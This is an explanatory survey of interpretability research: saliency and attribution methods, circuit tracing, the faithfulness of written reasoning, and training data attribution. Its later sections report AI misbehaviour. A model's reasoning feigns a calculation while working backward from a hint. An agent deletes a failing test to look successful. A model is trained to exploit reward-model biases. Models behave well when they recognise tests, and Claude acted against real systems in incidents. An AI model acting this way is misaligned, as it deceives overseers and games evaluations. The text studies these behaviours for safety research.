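A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers. Gradient methods score every number in the list and add up the scores for each token. Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the baseline, although it doesn't correspond to any word. They applied the method to a model that predicted what type of answer a question called for. It attributed the prediction of a numeric answer to "how many", as it should, but it attributed a yes-or-no prediction to the name "charles", which looks like an accident of the training data. SHAP and LIME instead remove or replace tokens, which can produce text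 unlike anything in the model's training data.

A chatbot's answer also consists of many decisions. An attribution normally explains the score of one generated token, so an answer of 200 tokens needs 200 attributions or some way to combine them. Attention heads further complicate methods that pass scores backwards through the network. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses a common solution, which is to treat the attention pattern as fixed. The resulting scores leave out how the input produced that pattern, which may be what a user wants to know.

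### Randomising the network

A plausible heatmap, such as one that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog, might look the same whatever the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

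The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions using the last convolutional layer, both passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

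With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the team had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. The outline remained because the method multiplies by the input, which adds the picture's structure to the map whatever the gradients are. A person looking at the map could easily mistake a randomised network for a working one.

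*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. When a picture contains one centred object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both trace it. The study used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and their maps for trained networks differed visibly from those for a random one. Guided backpropagation may therefore still be useful on some tasks despite its 2018 failure, though that failure does show that a plausible map of a single object is very weak evidence.

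*Playing the Network Backward* adds that similar heatmaps can come from different calculations. It describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between two of these distributions. This distance distinguished trained networks from randomised ones even where their heatmaps looked alike. That helps researchers who can measure the distance, but a doctor or loan officer sees only the heatmap.

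### Deleting pixels and retraining

If a method has found the important pixels, deleting them should reduce the network's accuracy. But accuracy may also fall simply because the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrained the network after the deletion. They replaced the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, and trained five new networks for each setting on three large image collections.

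On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the original network was right 76.68% of the time. When 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.53% with it, so most pixels are evidently redundant. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than this random control at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting maps, did far better than random, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps, did not.

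*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar split on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for deep networks, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and three other methods identified pixels whose removal did reduce accuracy. The paper suggests that smooth maps may have had an advantage. Smoothing the maps from its own method improved their performance to match the best methods.

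*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test has a persistent bias linked to how blurry the maps are, so a map may score well because it is smooth rather than because it is accurate. A likely reason is that a speckled map removes scattered pixels, which a new network can fill in from their neighbours, while a smooth map removes whole objects. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects.

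Retraining also produces a different network from the one being explained. In the min(1, x1 + x2) example, suppose x1 and x2 always have the same value. A model retrained without x1 can do just as well with x2, so x1 would appear worthless in the test however much the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend testing several levels of deletion, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant copy is removed. Their results are strong evidence that the basic methods do not find the pixels that carry the most information about the label, but weaker evidence about which pixels a particular trained network used.

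### Evidence that is missing from the image

Deletion can test only features that are present in an image, but a network can also rely on the absence of a feature. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activity. Such a neuron can be built with a positive weight from something common and a negative weight from the concept. In a small experiment, they trained a network to classify whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had learned a negative weight on green, but integrated gradients highlighted only the red and blue pixels, because the image had no green pixel to score.

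One way to find features whose absence a network relies on is to explain its output for one class on images from other classes. If a network recognises one breed of dog partly by the absence of another breed's snout, the snout will get a negative score for the first breed in pictures of the second. Another way is to search for the image patches that lower a neuron's activity most.

To test whether large image networks use the absence of features, researchers took the 100 images that most activated each neuron near the end of a network and pasted a small patch into a corner. In the network VGG19, average activity was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with the patch that a search had found for that neuron. Two other networks showed the same pattern. The much smaller drop with random patches shows that the larger drop is not just a reaction to an odd-looking picture.

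A network can also use the absence of a feature as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues trained networks to tell benign from malignant skin lesions on images where every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. An existing correction penalises the network during training if the patch gets a high attribution score for "benign". Their version also penalises the patch's score for "malignant", to stop the network from treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer.

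| Correction during training | Average accuracy, no patches | Average accuracy, patches on malignant lesions only | Accuracy on malignant lesions with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Presence of patch | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Presence and absence of patch | 81% | 59% | 43% |

A network trained on images without the bias also averaged 81%, and the team concludes that its correction removed the shortcut. That conclusion may be too strong, because the corrected network still missed more than half of the malignant lesions when a patch was in the picture (last column).

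### Disagreement between methods

People often run several of these tools on the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan where one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it favouring approval.

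The interviewees mostly ignored differences in score size, because the methods use different scales. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three inputs get 0.6. The researchers compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across model types. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

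When 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of their responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know what to do. Disagreement does not by itself mean that a method is broken. The two answers for min(x1, x2) are both calculated correctly, but they answer different questions, and the user has to know which question matters.

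Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, not that scores add up. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, some equally accurate models will rely more on one and some on the other, so a faithful ranking has to change between models and can't be stable. Declaring a tie avoids the conflict but gives up completeness, while averaging over many models gives up strict faithfulness to any one of them. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. In lending, the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant needs an explanation of the model that refused the loan, while a researcher studying what predicts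 default may prefer the average.

### What complete scores cannot guarantee

Suppose a user has a definite question about a network's behaviour near one input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot in general answer it. Their theorem has three premises:

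- The method is complete. Also, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the method scores each input from its own function alone.
- The input can vary within some range around its current value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range that the question concerns.
- The model could be any member of a rich class that includes many functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

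No rule based only on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. Suppose a rule must decide whether a model's output rises or falls with an input. Its guaranteed success rate for "rises" is its lowest success rate over all models whose output does rise, and likewise for "falls". Ignoring the scores and guessing "rises" with probability p gives guaranteed rates of p and 1 − p, which sum to 1. No rule based only on the scores can have a higher sum.

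An input can have the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose each model has a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. One model is f(x) = x. The other rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so by completeness x has a score of 1 in both models. But a slight increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second. The score depends on the total change from the baseline, which a flexible model can produce in many ways.

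A score of zero is no safer to interpret, as the two-unit network from the previous section shows. At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both inputs have Shapley values and integrated-gradients scores of 0, although changing either input alone to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. The plain gradient is −1 for each input, which correctly describes small changes. A Shapley value near zero does not, in general, mean that an input has no effect, but a clinical study cited by Bilodeau and colleagues concluded from such values that certain eligibility criteria for a cancer trial had no effect on the result.

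Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the theorem's requirements, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* isn't quite right to describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The trouble is that satisfying these requirements doesn't answer the user's question.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such awkward models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result for an average over random polynomial models, and the methods failed in their experiments on eight tabular and image datasets too. The theorem does not rule out relying on the scores when someone can justify a stronger assumption about the model. If the model is linear, for example, the scores do determine its behaviour.

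A practical approach is to define the question and then query the model directly. To find out whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, for example, a user can change the watermark many times and record the outputs. This takes little compute and measures what the user cares about, but the user must already suspect the watermark.

### The horse and the photographer's tag

Attribution can raise a suspicion about what a model relies on, which researchers can then test by editing the input. The best-known case is an image classifier that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described in 2019, which recognised horses well on a standard test. The team made heatmaps of its decisions using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The heatmaps were brightest at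 the bottom of the picture, where many of the horse photographs carried a photographer's tag. When the team removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it reported a horse.

The test accuracy did not reveal the shortcut because the test photographs carried the same tags. The classifier was an older type of model than a deep network, but deep networks learn the same kind of shortcut. The case is convincing because the heatmap suggested a cause and the edits confirmed it. It also shows a flaw in a popular way of grading heatmaps, by how much of the score falls on the labelled object. A perfectly faithful map of the horse classifier would do badly on this measure, which *Playing the Network Backward* uses to compare methods.

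Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations could help people notice that a classifier relies on a misleading cue. They trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

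"Why Should I Trust You?" examined a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from ones about atheism. It was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new set of web pages about religion, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained on cleaned text was right on 88.6% of the original test messages and 69.0% of the new pages. Most crowd workers without training in machine learning could pick the better of the two classifiers from the explanations.

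These are good results, but the shortcuts were easy to recognise once highlighted, because a tag, a patch of snow or a header word is visible and obviously irrelevant. Other studies have used harder cases. In 2020 Julius Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge whether image classifiers were fit for use. The participants mostly went by whether the predicted labels were right, and the heatmaps did little to help them spot defective models. A 2022 study led by Adebayo looked at shortcuts that the user did not know about in advance. The explanations were ineffective at revealing them, especially when the shortcut was something like a blurred background rather than a distinct object. Some attribution maps even made a model appear to rely on a spurious signal when it did not.

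A heatmap can mark a blurred background as important, but it cannot show whether the colour, the scenery or the blur made the difference. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work in which even data scientists misunderstood such tools and could not use them effectively to debug models. On this evidence, heatmaps are a reasonable source of hypotheses, but a heatmap that shows nothing unusual is no reason to think that a model has no shortcuts.

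### Axioms, tasks and reporting standards

Experimental tests of attribution are hard to interpret because, when a network does badly on an altered picture, the alteration, the network or the attribution method might be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that reliably separated these explanations, so they started from axioms, requirements that any method should meet. One is that two networks with identical outputs for every input must get identical scores, however their weights are arranged. Another is that symmetric inputs with equal values must get equal scores. They prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from the baseline, only integrated gradients always treats symmetric inputs equally.

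Axioms rule out real defects. Guided backpropagation, for instance, can give zero to the only input that differs from the baseline even though the output has changed. But the axioms don't determine the baseline, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual set is too restrictive because it leads every method towards the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline. They keep only the requirement that an input's score for a sum of models equals the sum of its scores for each model, and build new methods from it. In their simplest two-input version, an input's score is the model's average output when that input is held fixed and the other varies from 0 to 1. For the two-unit network at (1, 1), this gives both inputs 0.5 instead of 0. However, x1 would also get 0.5 if its value were 0, so the score still doesn't show how changing x1 would affect the output.

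A more promising reply is to test each method on the job it will be used for. A method may work well for finding the relevant object in a cluttered picture even if it can't predict how a decision would change if an applicant's income did. The students who spotted the snow needed only a clue. An engineer who wants to remove a shortcut can do as Hesse and colleagues did and judge an attribution method by whether the retrained network does better on pictures without the shortcut.

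*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution depends on assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. It traces most disagreements to five choices: how to represent a missing input, what baseline to use, what path to follow from it, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity the method passes back through the network. Reporting these choices lets a reader check what a number means, though it won't make a bad explanation faithful or stop someone from choosing a baseline that flatters the model. For example, "Debt lowered this applicant's score by 31.5 points" is a claim about the lender's network only if the lender adds that the comparison is with someone who has the same income, no debt and no missed payments.

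## Tracing the computation inside the network

The attribution score shows only that debt lowered the applicant's score by 31.5 points. Inspecting the lender's network also shows that 24 of those points came through unit A and 7.5 through unit B. Language models have far too many neurons to inspect by hand, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore translate the network's activity into parts they can name, then trace how those parts affect one another on a particular input.

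### Replacing neurons with features

The standard tool for this translation is a sparse autoencoder, a simpler second network that researchers train on the activity of one layer. It converts the layer's numbers, x, into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds x from the list:

a = ReLU(E x + b)

rebuilt x = a1 × d1 + a2 × d2 + …

E contains learned weights, and b contains learned constants. Each a is the activity of one feature, and each d is that feature's direction, the pattern of neuron activity that it contributes. These features are patterns inside the network, unlike the input features of the previous section. Training lowers the sum of the squared difference between x and its rebuilt version and a penalty for active features. If the penalty is too small, too many features are active at once, but a penalty that is too large leaves out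 much of the layer's activity.

In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons hold three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the autoencoder multiplies the activity x by each direction and sets negative results to zero. A text with only the first concept has x = (1, 0), which gives features of 1, 0 and 0, and the rebuilt activity is exact. A text with the first two concepts has x = (0.5, 0.87), which gives features of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These are the right concepts at half their strength, so the rebuilt activity is only half of x.

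A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity but not the calculation that produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024 that this calculation is hard to trace because a feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear step. They instead used a transcoder, which takes the input to an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output using sparse features. MLP layers process each token separately. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder and read the connections between features directly.

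*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

### Building an attribution graph

To explain one answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a copy of the network for that prompt alone. Features replace the MLP neurons, and the attention patterns keep the values they had in the original. Error nodes supply whatever activity the transcoder failed to reproduce. With all this fixed, the effect of feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

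contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The input to t is the sum of these contributions. For example, if a "Texas" feature had an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 1 to that feature's input.

An attribution graph shows active features, input tokens, errors and candidate outputs as nodes, and their contributions to one another as edges. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. Researchers label and group the remaining features by hand. Anthropic released tools for generating these graphs for open-weight models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

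The error nodes guarantee that the copy gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so matching outputs are not evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. Researchers test the graph by changing features inside the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

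The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then helped activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skipped the Texas step.

After labelling and grouping the features, the team tested the groups by suppressing one at a time, setting its activity to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features, had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and led the model to name other state capitals. When the team suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

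In the most convincing test, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain that result. When the team swapped in places other than American states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

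These tests have limits. Multiplying a feature's activity by a negative number changes it more than switching it off does, and may produce activity that the network would never reach by itself. Some effects on other features also match the graph automatically because of how Lindsey and colleagues make the edits, so the team relies most on changes in the model's output.

### What the graphs leave out

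The Dallas example was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the published cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the loss is activity that the features fail to reproduce. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for an 18-layer research model. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the research model with its MLP layers replaced and without error nodes. The modified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. In the graph for a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the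 team could not trace why the model had refused.

Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they leave out more of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features active around that letter in the question, but it did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as the correct year, because the model did that through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

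Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had more specialised features. Labelling is error-prone even in arithmetic, where the team could check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented only the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

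A more serious worry is that a transcoder may reproduce a network's activity without following the same steps. Suppose the network computes B from A and then C from B. A cross-layer feature can write to several later layers, so the transcoder can learn to produce both B and C directly from A. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network whose true circuit is known, and finds that the usual penalties for active features can encourage such shortcuts. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar risk. When they changed activity in both the original network and the copy, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

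Researchers also disagree about whether sparse features were the right place to start. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that using features for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that most neurons in large language models are already readable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this solid work but warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. If Cammarata is right, researchers could build graphs from neurons without first translating them into sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and got useful graphs, though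 transcoders did substantially better on their measures.

### Splitting the weights instead

Transcoders imitate a network's activity with parts that the network doesn't have. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by splitting the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U1 V1ᵀ + U2 V2ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the incoming activity along one direction, V, and writes the result along another direction, U. The small language model used about 10,000 pieces, and each token needed 205 of them on average.

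A piece counts as unimportant for an input only if researchers can remove it, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, without much effect on the output. This test is stricter than only checking what happens when all of them are removed at once. If one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing just one changes it, so both matter. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training program samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most.

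The search made a large difference on the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Without the search, six pieces seemed to explain this, and with only those six the probability was 0.895. They formed two paths, one that carried the femaleness of "princess" forward and one that detected a verb and promoted a pronoun. But when the search chose how much of every other piece to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces could not suppress other calculations that favoured different words.

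When the team used the search while choosing pieces, the graph grew to 150 of them. It was still incomplete, since the search could still lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are too simple for the same reason. This is a good argument against trusting a circuit merely because it gives the right answer by itself.

The decomposition as a whole is also imperfect. With the unimportant pieces wholly or partly removed, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training compute. A longer search could still find combinations of removals that drastically changed the output.

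Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph without the original model. In the lender's network, the edges from debt and missed payments into unit B would each be 2 for the refused applicant. Unlike the formula for B, those numbers don't show that B stops at zero, so nobody can use them to predict the score of someone with no missed payments. A full explanation would recover such formulas throughout the network and could run in its place.

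Editing the model is a more practical test of understanding. The team picked a piece of the model that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but the team had deliberately chosen an easy case, and a common fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

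### The model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this working is another candidate explanation for the answer. Unlike an explanation that a user requests afterwards, it can be part of the cause, because it is part of the input from which the model generates the answer. But the answer may also depend on calculations that never appear in the text.

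Young's hint experiments, described earlier, are one test of faithfulness. When a hint changed the answer, the working omitted it in about 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Researchers can also edit the working, for example by deleting a step or inserting a mistake, and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that step. Neither test is conclusive, because the working may mention a hint without describing how it was used, and the model may correct an inserted mistake.

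Attribution graphs allow a more direct check. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that somebody had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated the value. The correct value, in radians, is about 0.76. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved its response away from 0.8.

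The team then varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the model's working consistently ended at the answer the prompt suggested. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, the model always found 8 and finished with the correct answer. So the same model's working can be faithful on one problem and misleading on another, although both look like ordinary arithmetic. However, the team had a clear guess about what they would find, and the graph did not explain why the model attended to the hint.

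Written reasoning can help a monitor catch problems even when it is not fully faithful. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test to make its results look better, a monitor can stop it, even if the text omits other things. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A later section describes hiring decisions in which a bias affected the outcome but did not appear in the reasoning. Written reasoning is most informative on tasks that a model cannot complete without writing down intermediate results, because the text must then include some of the actual computation.

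Newer models may need to write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published account of the model's testing. According to the system card, the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

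### Monitoring and investigation

These findings are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Its main aim used to be a complete account of how networks work, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey's post of December 3, 2026. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It has already helped investigate cyber incidents in which Claude acted against real people and systems, where the question was often what the model had represented internally when it acted.

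Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested had influenced the change. Written answers are poor evidence on that question, since a model that recognises a test may behave well because of it.

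Several newer tools show only what a model represents at a given point in its computation, rather than the full graph. The Jacobian lens estimates how activity at a middle layer affects what comes later, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate the activity into words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes a version that sorts activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In early tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably. Sparse autoencoders also remain in use, and the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* presents a new variant.

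Activation oracles, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. An investigator could ask what a model had represented at a certain step and get a sentence instead of a list of features. But a trained network also produces that sentence, so it could be plausible without being faithful, and it needs the same tests as any other explanation.

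Lindsey, Gurnee and their colleagues had a chance to check their graphs against a known cause. An earlier team had trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The graphs linked such verses to features related to the biases, and suppressing these features cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. When the researchers ran ordinary training text through the model, one of the features was active almost only on passages about the invented study or its biases. That led them from a behaviour back to the documents behind it, but in this case they already knew which documents to expect. (A later section covers methods that use directions in a model's activity to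 rank training examples.)

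## Why one training example's influence is hard to trace

The team that traced the extra verses back to invented documents already knew which documents to suspect. A developer who finds a bad answer usually doesn't know which of billions of training sequences to examine. Training data attribution is the search for the sequences responsible for an output, and researchers call that output the query.

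Their standard measure is the leave-one-out effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, define it for a training example z as

effect of z = loss on the query without z − loss on the query with z

where "without z" refers to a model trained again on all the other examples. Suppose the full model gives an answer a probability of 0.50, a loss of 0.69, and the model trained without z gives it 0.49, a loss of 0.71. The effect is 0.02, so z made the answer slightly more likely. A negative effect would mean that z made it less likely.

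Measuring the influence of all n examples by retraining without each one takes n + 1 training runs, which is impractical for a large model. Even with unlimited computing power, many of the measured effects would be close to zero, hard to distinguish from random variation between runs, or misleading about what caused the model's answer.

### A small share of the loss

Training lowers the average loss over n examples, so each example has a weight of 1/n. The simplest possible model shows what this does. Suppose a lender predicts the same default risk for everyone, namely the average over its past loans. Removing a loan with outcome x (1 for a default, 0 for repayment) changes the prediction by

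(average − x) / (n − 1)

With a million past loans and a default rate of 5%, deleting one defaulted loan lowers the predicted default rate by about 0.0001 percentage points. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 1.8 billion sequences, so by this reasoning a typical sequence would affect its predictions far less.

In a neural network, the change is also spread over a huge number of parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that this leaves a weak signal buried in noise. They are right that nobody could find the example's trace by looking at individual weights, but spreading a change out does not by itself weaken its effect on the output. If an example raises each of a million parameters by a millionth, and the output rises by one unit for each unit increase in any of them, the output rises by 1. The effect is small because of the factor of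 1/n.

The 1/n argument also depends on all the examples affecting the same parameters. Suppose the lender keeps a separate average for each occupation, and its million loans include only four to lighthouse keepers, one of whom defaulted. The predicted risk for lighthouse keepers is 25%, but it would be 0% without the defaulted loan. That loan has a weight of only one in a million in the total loss, but it is one of just four loans that determine this prediction.

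Networks fall between these two cases because examples share some parameters more than others. So 1/n is a reasonable first guess at an example's influence when its pattern is common, but a poor one when its pattern is rare. An example with extreme values can also have more influence than this. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that in ordinary least-squares regression, a single outlier can move the fitted line by any amount.

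### Near-duplicates

Most things a language model learns appear many times in its training data. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses a simple model of this redundancy, in which the training set is made up of groups of interchangeable examples. A learner handles a whole group correctly if it has seen at least one member, and otherwise incurs a fixed penalty equal to the group's weight.

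A group with a weight of 0.1 might contain 1,000 web pages that all give the same fact about a medicine. Deleting any one page leaves 999 others, so each page's leave-one-out effect is exactly 0, even though deleting all 1,000 raises the loss by 0.1.

Shapley values, used earlier to divide a decision among its inputs, can also divide an effect among training examples. An example's Shapley value is its average contribution when the examples are added to the training set in random order. A page makes a difference only if it is the first of its group of 1,000 to be added. That has a probability of 1/1,000, and the page then contributes the full 0.1, so its Shapley value is 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001.

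| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of one page | 0 |
| Shapley value of one page | 0.0001 |
| Effect of deleting 999 pages | 0 |
| Effect of deleting all 1,000 pages | 0.1 |

Both measures are correct but easy to misread. A leave-one-out effect of zero means that deleting that one page would change nothing, even though the pages together taught the model the fact. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly among the pages, which might suit a scheme for paying authors, but it does not show what a deletion would do. For example, the Shapley values of 500 pages add up to 0.05, yet deleting those 500 pages has no effect.

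Bai and Zhi don't claim that real data meet their assumptions exactly. Real near-duplicates differ a little, so their leave-one-out effects would usually be small instead of zero. On features from real images, the groups accounted for between 46% and 74% of the variation in what the learner had to predict. The central idea held up better, since classifiers correctly classified only 0% to 5% of test images from classes absent from training. But the model fails when the groups that matter don't show up in the learner's features, as in a collection of bird photographs where the background misleads the classifier.

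Redundancy is also a problem when selecting training data by score. When Bai and Zhi used Shapley values to choose ten images from a ten-class collection, the selection covered six classes on average, compared with 9.7 for a method that accounted for the images already chosen.

### Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. If one model is trained with an example z and another without it, the difference between them reflects both the effect of z and this randomness.

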